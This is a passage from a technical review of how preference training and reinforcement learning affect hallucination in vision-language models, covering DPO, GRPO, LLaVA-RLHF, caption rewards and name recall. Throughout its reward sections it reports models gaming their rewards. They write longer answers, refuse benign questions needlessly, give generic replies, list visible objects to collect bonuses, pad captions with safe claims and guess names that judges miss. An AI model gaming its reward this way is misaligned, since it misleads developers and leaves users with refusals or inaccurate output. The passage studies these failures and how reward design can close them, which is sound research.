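| Chosen answers from the researchers' method | 4.5 | 15.4 |

Fine-tuning on captions from the stronger model doubled the share of answers with a hallucinated object (Hal), but the share of object mentions that were wrong rose by only about a fifth. This suggests that the fine-tuned model wrote longer captions. If errors were independent, the two figures would imply about five object mentions per caption before fine-tuning and ten after it. If captions had stayed at five mentions, the higher error rate would have raised Hal only to about 37%. Most of the increase may therefore come from the model mentioning more objects, although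 it also became somewhat less accurate per object. Chen and colleagues report no control for length.

The test also doesn't involve DPO. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a whole caption, while DPO mostly stops changing the model once the margin between the preferred and rejected answers is wide enough. If Yang and colleagues are right that a model learns little from unlikely answers under DPO, it should also learn few of the details in them. But the model could still learn a general habit, such as listing more objects, because that requires only small changes to the probabilities of many tokens.

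OPA-DPO's fine-tuning step trained LLaVA-1.5-7B partly on text that GPT-4V had corrected, and the model's Hal score on AMBER fell from 34.7% to 23.2%. GPT-4V made small corrections to what LLaVA had already written, whereas Qwen3-VL described each image afresh. Help from a stronger model therefore need not cause guessing. The danger seems to come from copying the stronger model's level of detail. One could test this directly by sorting the details in the stronger model's captions by whether the weaker model can confirm them when asked, then training on each group separately.

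LLaVA-1.5-7B can identify some of its own hallucinated objects when asked about them directly. Chen and colleagues asked it whether each object it had hallucinated was in the image and deleted those for which it answered no, which lowered CHAIRs from 49.0% to 36.0%. Their method, OSCAR, uses this ability to build preference pairs. It tries different continuations sentence by sentence, uses the model to check whether each sentence mentions absent objects, and favours continuations that lead to good complete captions. After three rounds of DPO, CHAIRs was 27.6%.

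OSCAR supplements self-checking with the dataset's labels, giving a complete caption no credit if it mentions an object missing from them. After one round, CHAIRs was 45.6% without the part of the score that includes this check and 32.0% with the full method.

### When the model's own samples lack the right answer

Relying on a model's own answers can fail because all of them may be wrong. If a model gets a detail right one time in ten, five samples will include a correct version about 41% of the time, but this falls to about 5% if the model gets it right one time in a hundred. This matters for rare things and for proper names, where a model may give the same wrong name every time. When every sample is wrong, the chosen answer is wrong too, and DPO then makes the error more likely.

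The problem may be common. Yu and colleagues dropped every question for which all five sampled answers contained hallucinations or none did, which removed nearly half the data. When they kept those questions, the hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 65%, compared with 34% after filtering and 61% for the original model. Filtering improves training, but it also excludes the questions that the model always answers wrongly.

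FIRE-MPO and OPA-DPO avoid this by editing the model's own answer, adding the missing fact from an outside source and keeping most of the wording. The inserted words may still be very unlikely under the reference model, in which case DPO has the same difficulty with them as with any off-policy answer, though over less text. Fine-tuning on the corrected answers first, as OPA-DPO does, can make those words more likely, but it cannot help the model recognise something its vision encoder does not capture.

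## How do models exploit a separate reward model or automatic judge?

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a scorer rates them. The model can therefore find and repeat whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

Much recent work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each image the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the scorer gives each a reward $r^{(i)}$. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the group's mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

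$$\hat A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, as in the objective behind DPO.

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose seven captions score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.82 because the judge rewards its opening phrase. The eighth caption's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6. It would be the same if the seven had scored 0.2 and the eighth had scored 0.9 for being the only accurate one. If all eight captions contain the same wrong name and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

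### LLaVA-RLHF and the reward model that missed hallucinations

Reward hacking appeared in the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, LLaVA-RLHF. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose the one in each pair with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used that model to score new answers.

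The reward model started from the same kind of vision-language model it was supposed to correct, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. The team therefore gave it extra text about each image, either five human-written captions or three written explanations of the right answer. They also subtracted reward for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and for longer answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

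The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the general quality of the model's answers relative to those from a text-only GPT-4. Higher scores are better on MMHalBench, which the team created for this work.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
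| Reinforcement learning, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with extra facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the ordinary reward models, answer quality rose but the hallucination score did not change. Sun and colleagues explain that the model raised its reward by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones. A larger reward model raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers without making them more faithful. The last row combines the facts with both penalties, so it doesn't show how much the facts contributed.

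One of the team's examples of a more helpful answer shows the risk. When asked where a photograph was taken, the instruction-tuned model answered "the Houston airport". LLaVA-RLHF named the George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign showed the airport's name. According to the reference answer, the sign reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and Houston has more than one airport.

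### Choosing among answers with a reward model that relies on text

A reward model can also miss hallucinations because it hardly uses the image. Li and colleagues found that their reward models picked the preferred answer almost as accurately without images as with them. They also had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used such a reward model to select the one it scored highest. This is a mild form of optimisation because it involves no further training.

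Selecting answers with a reward model lowered scores in some cases, even though generating the answers took 64 times as much computation. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, a reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score from an average of 43.4 without selection to 39.9. One trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6. Hallucination scores improved with all three reward models, though, so a reward model can help reduce hallucination and still be misleading for other purposes.

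The remedy was to train a second reward model on the text alone and use it to find pairs that require the image. If $\mathcal{L}$ is a pair's loss under the main reward model and $\mathcal{L}_t$ its loss under the text-only one, the pair's weight in training is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

Suppose the main loss is 0.5. If the text reveals the answer and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is 0.02, the weight is about 0.04. If the text is misleading and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is 2, the weight is 0.8. With this weighting, no reward model lowered any score below what InternVL2-8B achieved without selection. The RLHF-V model now raised the MM-Vet score to 44.5. Average accuracy on the reward models' own datasets fell only slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%.

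These results suggest another reason why captions may have helped LLaVA-RLHF. The reward model could detect some hallucinations by comparing the answer with the caption, which is easier for it than checking the answer against the image.

### What happens when the reward checks only the outcome?

Yao, Wang and colleagues ran the most systematic study of the problem so far, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and varied the reward. In the main task, the model had to answer benign questions about images and refuse risky ones. They first trained it on 2,439 example answers, then used GRPO on 649 questions that were clearly benign or clearly risky. Some runs added about 260 ambiguous questions.

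The team compared three rewards, all computed by simple programs. The first, "outcome-only", gives points based on the question's risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The second, "answer-aware", shrinks those points and adds up to 3 for using words from a reference answer. The third also rewards mentions of things in the image. The table shows the points for refusing or answering under the first two rewards, before any points for matching the reference answer.

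| Question | Outcome-only, refuses | Outcome-only, answers | Answer-aware, refuses | Answer-aware, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The outcome-only reward favours answering a question that is certainly benign, but a model gets a higher average reward by refusing if it puts the chance that the question is risky above one in three. Apart from whether the response is a refusal, its content doesn't affect this reward. Each word subtracts 0.01 points, and a response of more than five words gets an extra 0.1. A helpful 100-word answer to a benign question therefore scores 0.6, while any six-word reply to the same question that isn't a refusal scores 1.54, even if it has nothing to do with the image.

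#### Measuring the hacking

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the "oracle", the stand-in for what developers really want. It received the image, the question, the risk label and a reference answer, and labelled a response as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or gave a generic answer. In this task, the oracle played no part in training. Yao and colleagues define two rates, where $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the response after reinforcement learning and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ the response before it:

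$$\text{RHR} = \Pr[\text{hacking}], \qquad \text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all responses after training that the oracle labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only the responses whose reward rose. Suppose the oracle labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, including 25 of the 50 whose reward rose. RHR is then 40% and NRFR is 50%, so hacking is more common among the responses whose reward rose.

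The oracle also scored each response from 0 to 10 before and after training. The average change in score is called the reward-oracle gap, and the share of responses that scored lower after training is called the worse rate.

| Model size | RHR, outcome-only (%) | RHR, answer-aware (%) | RHR, answer-aware plus image keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
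| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the outcome-only reward less often, although the hacking rate barely changed from 8B to 32B. The reward was still unsafe to use with the 32B model, whose responses scored 0.64 points lower on average after training, with 54.9% of them getting worse.

The answer-aware reward lowered the rate at every size. For a model unsure whether a question is benign or risky, the points in the earlier table favour refusal at almost the same level of doubt as before, about 36%. The keywords probably explain the drop on these questions, since an answer containing a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points for them. This check is crude, because even "the" counts as a word. With the answer-aware reward, the average oracle score rose at all four sizes, but by only 0.01 points for the 8B model, and 41.7% of that model's responses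 got worse.

Ambiguous questions increased hacking. For the 2B model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one.

NRFR exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both of these rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures, but the comparison alone can't establish this because NRFR doesn't account for whether the response was already bad before training. For example, a refusal that gained a little reward by becoming shorter would count as newly rewarded. The worse rate is more direct evidence, although the oracle's prompt identified which response came from the trained model, and this could have biased the scores.

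#### Evidence hacking

The third reward was meant to make the model pay attention to the image, but it made hacking slightly more common than the answer-aware reward did at every size. Before training, a large model had listed the visible things in each image, about 19 on average. Write $E$ for this list, $C$ for the distinct content words in a response and $R$ for those in the reference answer. The reward adds half of $e$ and subtracts 0.8 times $h$:

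$$e = 1.5\sqrt{\frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}}, \qquad h = 2\,\frac{|\{t \in C : t \notin R \cup E\}|}{|C|}$$

The first term rewards mentioning things on the list. The second, intended to catch hallucinations, penalises words found in neither the list nor the reference.

The researchers call the resulting exploit evidence hacking, in which the model mentions visual entities to collect the bonus without using them to answer the question. The formulas reward this in two ways. Suppose the list has 19 words, and a response has ten content words, none on the list and four unsupported. Adding ten words from the list raises the bonus by 0.54. It also reduces the penalty for unsupported words by 0.32, because the same four words are now a smaller share of the total. After the length penalty, the response gains about 0.76 points without correcting any of its original errors.

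Most of the added objects would really be in the image, so a measure like CHAIR would not count them as hallucinations. The CHAIR score might even improve, because correct mentions lower the share of mentions that are wrong. The keyword check also can't catch a false statement that uses listed words, such as saying a knife is on a chair when it is on the table.

In a separate task that involved answering questions about charts, the team replaced the keyword terms with scores from Qwen3-VL-235B. A response gained 1 point if its main claims were grounded in the image, gained 0.25 if they were partly grounded, and lost 1 if they were not. The team instructed the judge to reject refusals that merely list objects. Using the judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas keywords had raised it from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B model in the first task.

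Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of visual information. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the checker. In the chart task, the same model was also both the training judge and the oracle, so part of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The differences are also small. With 320 test questions in the first task, 2.2 points is about seven responses, although the direction was the same at all four model sizes.

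#### A reward for one sentence

The team also tested how quickly different algorithms exploit an obviously bad reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. With GRPO, between 48% and 53% of responses counted as hacking, depending on model size. The share was 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

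The researchers suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation dampens extreme rewards. If one response in eight contains the 5-point sentence and the rest score −1, that response's advantage is 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. The same division also magnifies trivial differences between captions.

All these rewards were automatic, so the experiments don't show how often models would exploit a reward learned from human preferences. The oracle was itself a model from the same family as the models being trained, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. Most of the failures were needless refusals and generic answers, which differ from inventing objects in a description.

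### Saying less or saying more

With captions, a model can raise its reward by mentioning too little or too much. Two quantities describe the problem. If $F$ is the set of facts in the image and $\Phi$ the set of facts a caption states,

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{|F \cap \Phi|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|F \cap \Phi|}{|F|}$$

For objects alone, correctness is one minus the share of wrong objects, and completeness is object recall.

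A reward for completeness alone encourages a captioning model to mention as much as possible, including things that aren't in the image. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that counts how many prepared questions about an image another model can answer from the caption. Late in training, the reward kept rising while correctness dropped markedly. The questions covered only some of the image, so the captioning model could invent details elsewhere without losing reward.

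A single overall score can have the opposite effect. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a captioning model, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. When the judge gave each caption one score from 0 to 10, the reward rose quickly and captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more facts left out. The judge's instructions called for good coverage of the image, but also for penalising hallucination more than omission, so the model was partly doing what the designers had requested. Hallucination and object coverage also fall together with several DPO methods.

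### Rewards that check separate claims

Three methods published in 2026 try to prevent both problems by checking individual claims.

| Method | How the scorer finds omissions | How the scorer finds errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (CCCaption) | Tries to answer prepared questions from the caption alone | Checks each claim in the caption against the image |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Compares the caption with a reference caption, then checks each difference against the image | The same comparison |
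| Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap* | Looks for facts in a reference caption that are missing, then checks them against the image | Looks for contradictions with the reference, then checks them against the image |

CCCaption uses four vision-language models to generate the questions, about ten for each of 44,000 images, so that one model's blind spots matter less. The reward is a weighted average of completeness and correctness. In 600 pairwise comparisons with three other models' captions, training raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average score from 41.4 to 46.4, where 0 means as many losses as wins and 100 means winning every time. The judge in those comparisons, Qwen3-VL-32B, had also generated some of the questions.

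When a reward averages correctness over claims, a model can raise its score by adding safe claims without removing the false ones. For example, a caption with five claims, one of them false, is 80% correct. Adding five safe claims, such as that the table has a surface, raises this to 90%. *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that captions can be correct and complete but still not useful, and adds a score for clarity, fluency and coherence.

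#### Pricing errors against omissions

The judge in ClaimDiff-RL lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. For each difference, it decides which caption the image supports, and it may find both right or both wrong. It then rates the severity of each error, with default weights of 1.6 for false claims, 1.25 for omissions and 1 for minor matters of style.

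Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the total weight of the model's errors and $E_B$ that of the reference's errors. There are two versions of the reward:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2 \times 1.6\,D}$$

Suppose there are four differences. The model has invented a fork, which adds 1.6, and left out a bowl, which adds 1.25, so $E_A = 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85$. The reference has one false claim, so $E_B = 1.6$. The first version gives 0.55 and the second gives 0.40. The second version compares the model with the reference, and it produced longer and more complete captions in the experiments.

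The severity weights let developers choose how much omission to accept in return for fewer errors. The next table gives average counts per caption for the second version of the reward, on 160 images with human-written reference captions.

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

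The starting model averaged 69.5 on a benchmark of captioning skills. Training with a single overall score from the judge as the reward lowered the average to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption and to 65.8 when it did not. The comparative claim-based reward raised the average to 71.5. With this reward, the score for counting objects rose from 44.1 to 49.8, but the score for identifying characters by name fell from 44.5 to 43.1.

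The researchers closed several loopholes in advance. A caption with no detected differences gets a neutral reward, because otherwise the model could get the full reward by writing something too vague to disagree with. The judge treats hedging as an error when the image is clear. A separate program counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one for every 90 words, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra phrase.

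Dividing by $D$ gives the model another way to raise its reward without fixing its errors. If the model adds four correct details that the reference lacks, the number of differences could double to eight. In the example above, $R_{\text{actor}}$ would then rise from 0.55 to 0.78 with the invented fork still in the caption. The paper warns that models may still repeat safe details, hedge in ways the program doesn't recognise, or exploit the judge's preferences. Performance also got worse after 200 training steps, and the team stopped training there.

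Three human experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels and agreed with 87% of them. Gemini's error counts per caption correlated only moderately with GPT-5.2's, at 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts, so omissions seem harder to judge. Gemini also wrote the training references, supplied the reward and counted the errors in the evaluation, so a bias in Gemini could raise both the reward and the measured results.

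#### Learning from an imperfect reference

VCap also compares two captions and uses the image to settle disagreements, but its first reference captions came from Qwen3-VL-8B itself, before VCap training. Lu and colleagues treat a reference as a random sample of facts for testing the caption, so it can be useful without being an example to imitate.

Suppose an image has $N$ facts and the reference mentions $m$ of them. A caption states $c$ correct facts and makes $k$ errors. If all of these fall at random, the chance that the caption covers every fact in the reference, and the chance that none of its errors contradicts the reference, are

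$$P_{\text{comp}} = \binom{c}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}, \qquad P_{\text{corr}} = \binom{N-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$.

Suppose a caption gets two of 20 facts wrong. If the reference mentions five of the 20, the chance that both errors go unnoticed is 55%. If it mentions only two, the chance is 81%. A reference that mentions fewer facts weakens the signal, but a caption still does best by including more correct facts and making fewer errors.

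The assumption of randomness is doubtful, however, because the first references came from the same model that training then improved, so both are likely to overlook the same small objects. If a fact never appears in the references, comparing a response with them can't reveal that the response omits it. An invented object can also go unpunished if it doesn't contradict anything in the reference. The actual reward is a weighted sum of a judge's scores for correctness, completeness and text quality, rather than this probability.

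Training still raised factuality on CapMAS, a captioning benchmark, from 76.3 to 81.5 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.0. The team then had the trained model write new references and trained the original model again, which brought factuality to 86.4 and coverage to 74.2. GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 for factuality and 73.9 for coverage. Without the correctness score, factuality after the first round was only 76.0, so rewarding completeness alone had not made captions more accurate.

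Another ablation shows that the judge got most of its useful information from comparing two captions, as the reward model in LLaVA-RLHF may have done. When the researchers hid the image from the judge, the CapMAS average fell only from 81.5 to 81.0. When they hid the reference caption instead, it fell to 77.7, slightly below the untrained model's 77.9.

As a check partly independent of automatic judges, human annotators reviewed possible errors and omissions that a model had identified in captions of 500 images. VCap's captions had 494 confirmed errors, compared with 442 for Seed 2.0 Pro, which had the fewest, and 996 for GPT-5.4. The reward ranked pairs of captions as the annotators did 61.1% of the time. The team compares this with 50% for random guessing, but the rate for guessing would be somewhat higher because ties counted as agreement.

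VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, against 497 for Seed 2.0 Pro and 372 for GPT-5.4. Although they were three times as long as Seed 2.0 Pro's, they left out only about 4% fewer facts (4,137 against 4,289). The reward does little to discourage long captions, because conciseness is only one part of the text-quality score, which makes up at most a tenth of the total reward.

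## Why do models invent names, and does preference training make this better or worse?

To say which tower a photograph shows, a model must recall the tower's name as well as recognise that it is a tower. A model can be good at recognising objects and bad at recalling names, so a fall in invented objects is not evidence of a fall in invented names.

CHAIR, AMBER and POPE test only the first task, as does NAME-Bench, despite its name. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which introduced NAME-Bench, finds mentions by searching captions for the 80 MSCOCO categories and their synonyms.

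### How often do models get names wrong?

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests naming directly with 3,500 questions about landmarks, brands, people, species and other things. It excludes images containing text that would give the answer away. An answer has to be as specific as the reference, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The table leaves out the questions about people, which several closed models mostly refused to answer.

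| Model | Right (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Wrong or too general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.1 got fewer names right than GPT-5.2 but also gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined more often. Accuracy alone would hide this.

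The error rates would probably be lower on everyday photographs, because the team dropped every question that five leading models all answered correctly and removed some of the other easy ones. Some of the errors are general answers such as "flower", which are unhelpful but not invented. Newer models do better, and the best published score listed on LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* page is 58.1.

The models were also far too confident. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer, Gemini 3 Pro gave 95% or more in over 85% of cases. The researchers suspect that training methods that favour assertive answers contribute to this overconfidence, but they have not fully measured the effect of reinforcement learning.

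### Missing knowledge or a missed clue?

Harder WorldVQA questions tend to concern rarer things, which suggests that models often lack the knowledge to answer them. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that models also fail to use knowledge they have. They tested four models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. The 1,257 test questions asked for a fact about something that only the image identified, such as when a particular tower was built.

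In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the thing in the picture. When given the correct name instead of the image, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. They could usually recall the fact but had attached the wrong name to the image.

To find out what kind of reasoning helps, the team chose naming questions that a model got right in one to seven of eight attempts. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong name, inserted either a general description of the image or a clue, and let the model continue. A clue is a distinctive detail that points to the answer, such as a pair of keys that points to Saint Peter in a painting of two bearded men.

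| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy compared with inserting nothing. Inserting the right detail improved accuracy even after the model had proposed a wrong name, but inserting more description barely helped.

These clues are strong hints, though. GPT-6.1 Sol was given the correct answer when it proposed them, and the team kept only those from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without the image. A model could therefore have recovered the name from the inserted text alone. The experiment shows that models can use a decisive clue when given one, but it doesn't show that they can find one themselves. The study also doesn't compare the models' results with and without reasoning, so it doesn't establish whether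 reasoning improves naming overall.

### Rewarding the clue as well as the name

The team's remedy, ClueRL, adds a second reward to GRPO. A judge gives each response $r = 1$ for the right name and $c = 1$ if its reasoning correctly states at least one clue from a prepared list. The method standardises each reward within the group of eight responses to get two advantages, $\hat A_i$ and $\hat A_i^c$. The advantage for token $t$ of response $i$ is then

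$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \hat A_i + \lambda\,\dfrac{\bar L}{|S_i|}\,\hat A_i^c & \text{if } t \in S_i \\[4pt] \hat A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of tokens that state the clue, $\bar L$ is the average response length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the clue reward. Suppose responses average 2,000 tokens, the clue takes up 20 and $\lambda = 0.7$. The clue advantage is then multiplied by 70 on those 20 tokens. Training can reinforce a correctly spotted clue even when the response ends with the wrong name.

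The next table gives naming accuracy for two Qwen3.5 models. The average covers WorldVQA and two other benchmarks.

| Training | 4B, WorldVQA (%) | 4B, average (%) | 9B, WorldVQA (%) | 9B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 32.6 | 20.5 | 35.6 |
| GRPO, reward for the name only | 18.3 | 33.8 | 21.1 | 36.8 |
| ClueRL | 19.0 | 34.5 | 22.3 | 37.7 |

The researchers removed training images of anything that appeared in the tests, so the models did not simply memorise the answers. But the gains are small, and the 4B model still fails on 81% of the WorldVQA questions. Only 30.4% of those questions had a usable clue in the image. On these, the trained 4B model mentioned a clue 63.2% of the time, up from 59.0%, but named the entity correctly only 28.2% of the time. So in at least a third of these cases, it mentioned a clue and still failed to give the right name. Missing knowledge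 still seems to be the larger problem for models of this size.

Min and colleagues did not measure how often models cite details that are absent from the image. Their mention rate counts only clues known to be there. The reward also does not penalise invented details, and it gives the full point for one real clue. A model could therefore raise its reward by listing many possible details, much as it can with bonuses for mentioning entities. The researchers acknowledge that ClueRL does not explicitly prevent models from inventing details.

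### When does guessing a name pay?

ClueRL's reward for the answer is 1 for the right name and 0 for anything else. A wrong name earns the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. A judge that penalises wrong names changes this incentive, but only if it can detect them.

The following illustration uses made-up scores. A judge gives 1 point for a right name, 1 for a wrong name that it fails to detect, −1 for a wrong name that it detects, and 0.2 for a generic description such as "a stone bridge". Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right and $d$ the share of wrong names that the judge detects. The expected score for giving a name is

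$$p + (1 - p)\big[(1 - d) - d\big] = 1 - 2(1 - p)d$$

This is higher than 0.2 whenever $d < 0.4/(1 - p)$.

| Chance that the name is right | Naming pays if the judge detects fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% of wrong names |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 100% |

When a model has a 30% chance of being right, giving a name scores higher on average than leaving it out, unless the judge catches more than about 57% of wrong names. If the judge catches half of them, naming scores 0.3 on average, even though 70% of the names are wrong. If it catches fewer than 40%, even names that are certain to be wrong score higher on average than no name.

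The same judge could also mislead DPO. Suppose it compares a named answer with a generic one and prefers the name unless it detects an error. With $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, it would choose the named answer in 65% of pairs, and more than half of those names would be wrong. DPO would then teach the model to give names more often without teaching it which names are right.

How a text model handles uncertainty can greatly affect how often it hallucinates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models each described 38.8% of entities correctly, but one hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and the other on 58.7%. The first hallucinated less because it declined to answer far more often.

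Training can change this habit. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" led a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to give that answer on 41.0% of multiple-choice medical questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made a smaller model decline every question. On open-ended questions, which are closer to naming, the method failed to reduce hallucination because the models rarely said "I don't know", so training had little to reinforce. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training with a reward that checked answers against retrieved documents taught another text model to decline mainly the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

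Developers have applied the same idea to images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses DPO to favour honest refusals over hallucinated answers. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, reward a more general term instead. They want to make a model forget certain faces or objects, and they warn that penalising a name without offering an alternative can lead the model to invent something unrelated.

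However, their reward for names the model should keep has a loophole. As written, it gives full marks if the answer contains any retained name, even if it isn't the name of the person in the picture.

### EMPO's entities are not necessarily names

Entity-centric multimodal preference optimisation (EMPO) treats almost any content word as an entity, so it does not specifically target invented names. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) build three kinds of contrast from existing training data.

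- For images, GPT-4o-mini lists entities in the question and answer, and an object detector locates them. An image generator then removes 30% of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives.
- For instructions, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the chosen entities and their attributes and relations. The new question has the same structure but a different meaning.
- For answers, the method depends on the dataset. With POVID, a model answers using the altered image and instruction, and its answer becomes the rejected one. With RLAIF-V, another model ranks two answers from LLaVA-1.5.

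Write $\hat r_w = \hat r_\theta(m_w, q_w, y_w)$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer with the original image and instruction. The loss compares it with the reward after changing each part in turn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_\theta(m_l, q_w, y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_\theta(m_w, q_l, y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_\theta(m_w, q_w, y_l)\big)$$

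The first two terms compare different inputs, so the objection about mDPO's missing normalising term applies to both. EMPO also multiplies the log-probabilities of entity tokens by 0.7 and those of other tokens by 0.3, which gives entity tokens about 2.3 times as much influence.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The ablations in the last four rows use RLAIF-V data.

| Training | Object HalBench CHAIRs (%) | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) |
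|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| DPO, POVID data | 48.9 | 56.0 |
| EMPO, POVID data | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| DPO, RLAIF-V data | 19.1 | 36.6 |
| EMPO, RLAIF-V data | 7.2 | 25.6 |
| EMPO without the image loss | 10.8 | 34.4 |
| EMPO without the instruction loss | 8.5 | 30.9 |
| EMPO without the answer loss | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| EMPO without token weights | 7.5 | 28.1 |

EMPO beat DPO on both datasets, and each of the three losses helped. The token weights made little difference on Object HalBench. The choice of data mattered more than the method, since plain DPO with RLAIF-V data did much better than EMPO with POVID data. EMPO reduced Object HalBench hallucinations by about 63% compared with DPO on the same data. The paper's introduction gives the reduction compared with DPO as 85.9%, but that is roughly the reduction from the model before preference training.

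Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the edited entities are proper names. They prompt GPT-4o-mini for named people, places and organisations, but also for common nouns, verbs and adjectives. RLAIF-V draws some images from a landmark dataset, so its answers probably include some names. However, Object HalBench covers only common objects, and the paper reports no separate results for names on any benchmark, so its results are evidence about objects. To teach naming, a preference pair would need to contrast, say, "Ponte Vecchio" with "Rialto Bridge" for the same photograph, and whoever labelled it would have to know which was right.

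### Has anyone counted invented names before and after training?

No published study appears to have counted invented people, landmarks or brands before and after preference training. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed. Min and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct names slightly raised naming accuracy, but they do not separate wrong names from refusals. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the score for identifying characters by name fell slightly after training.

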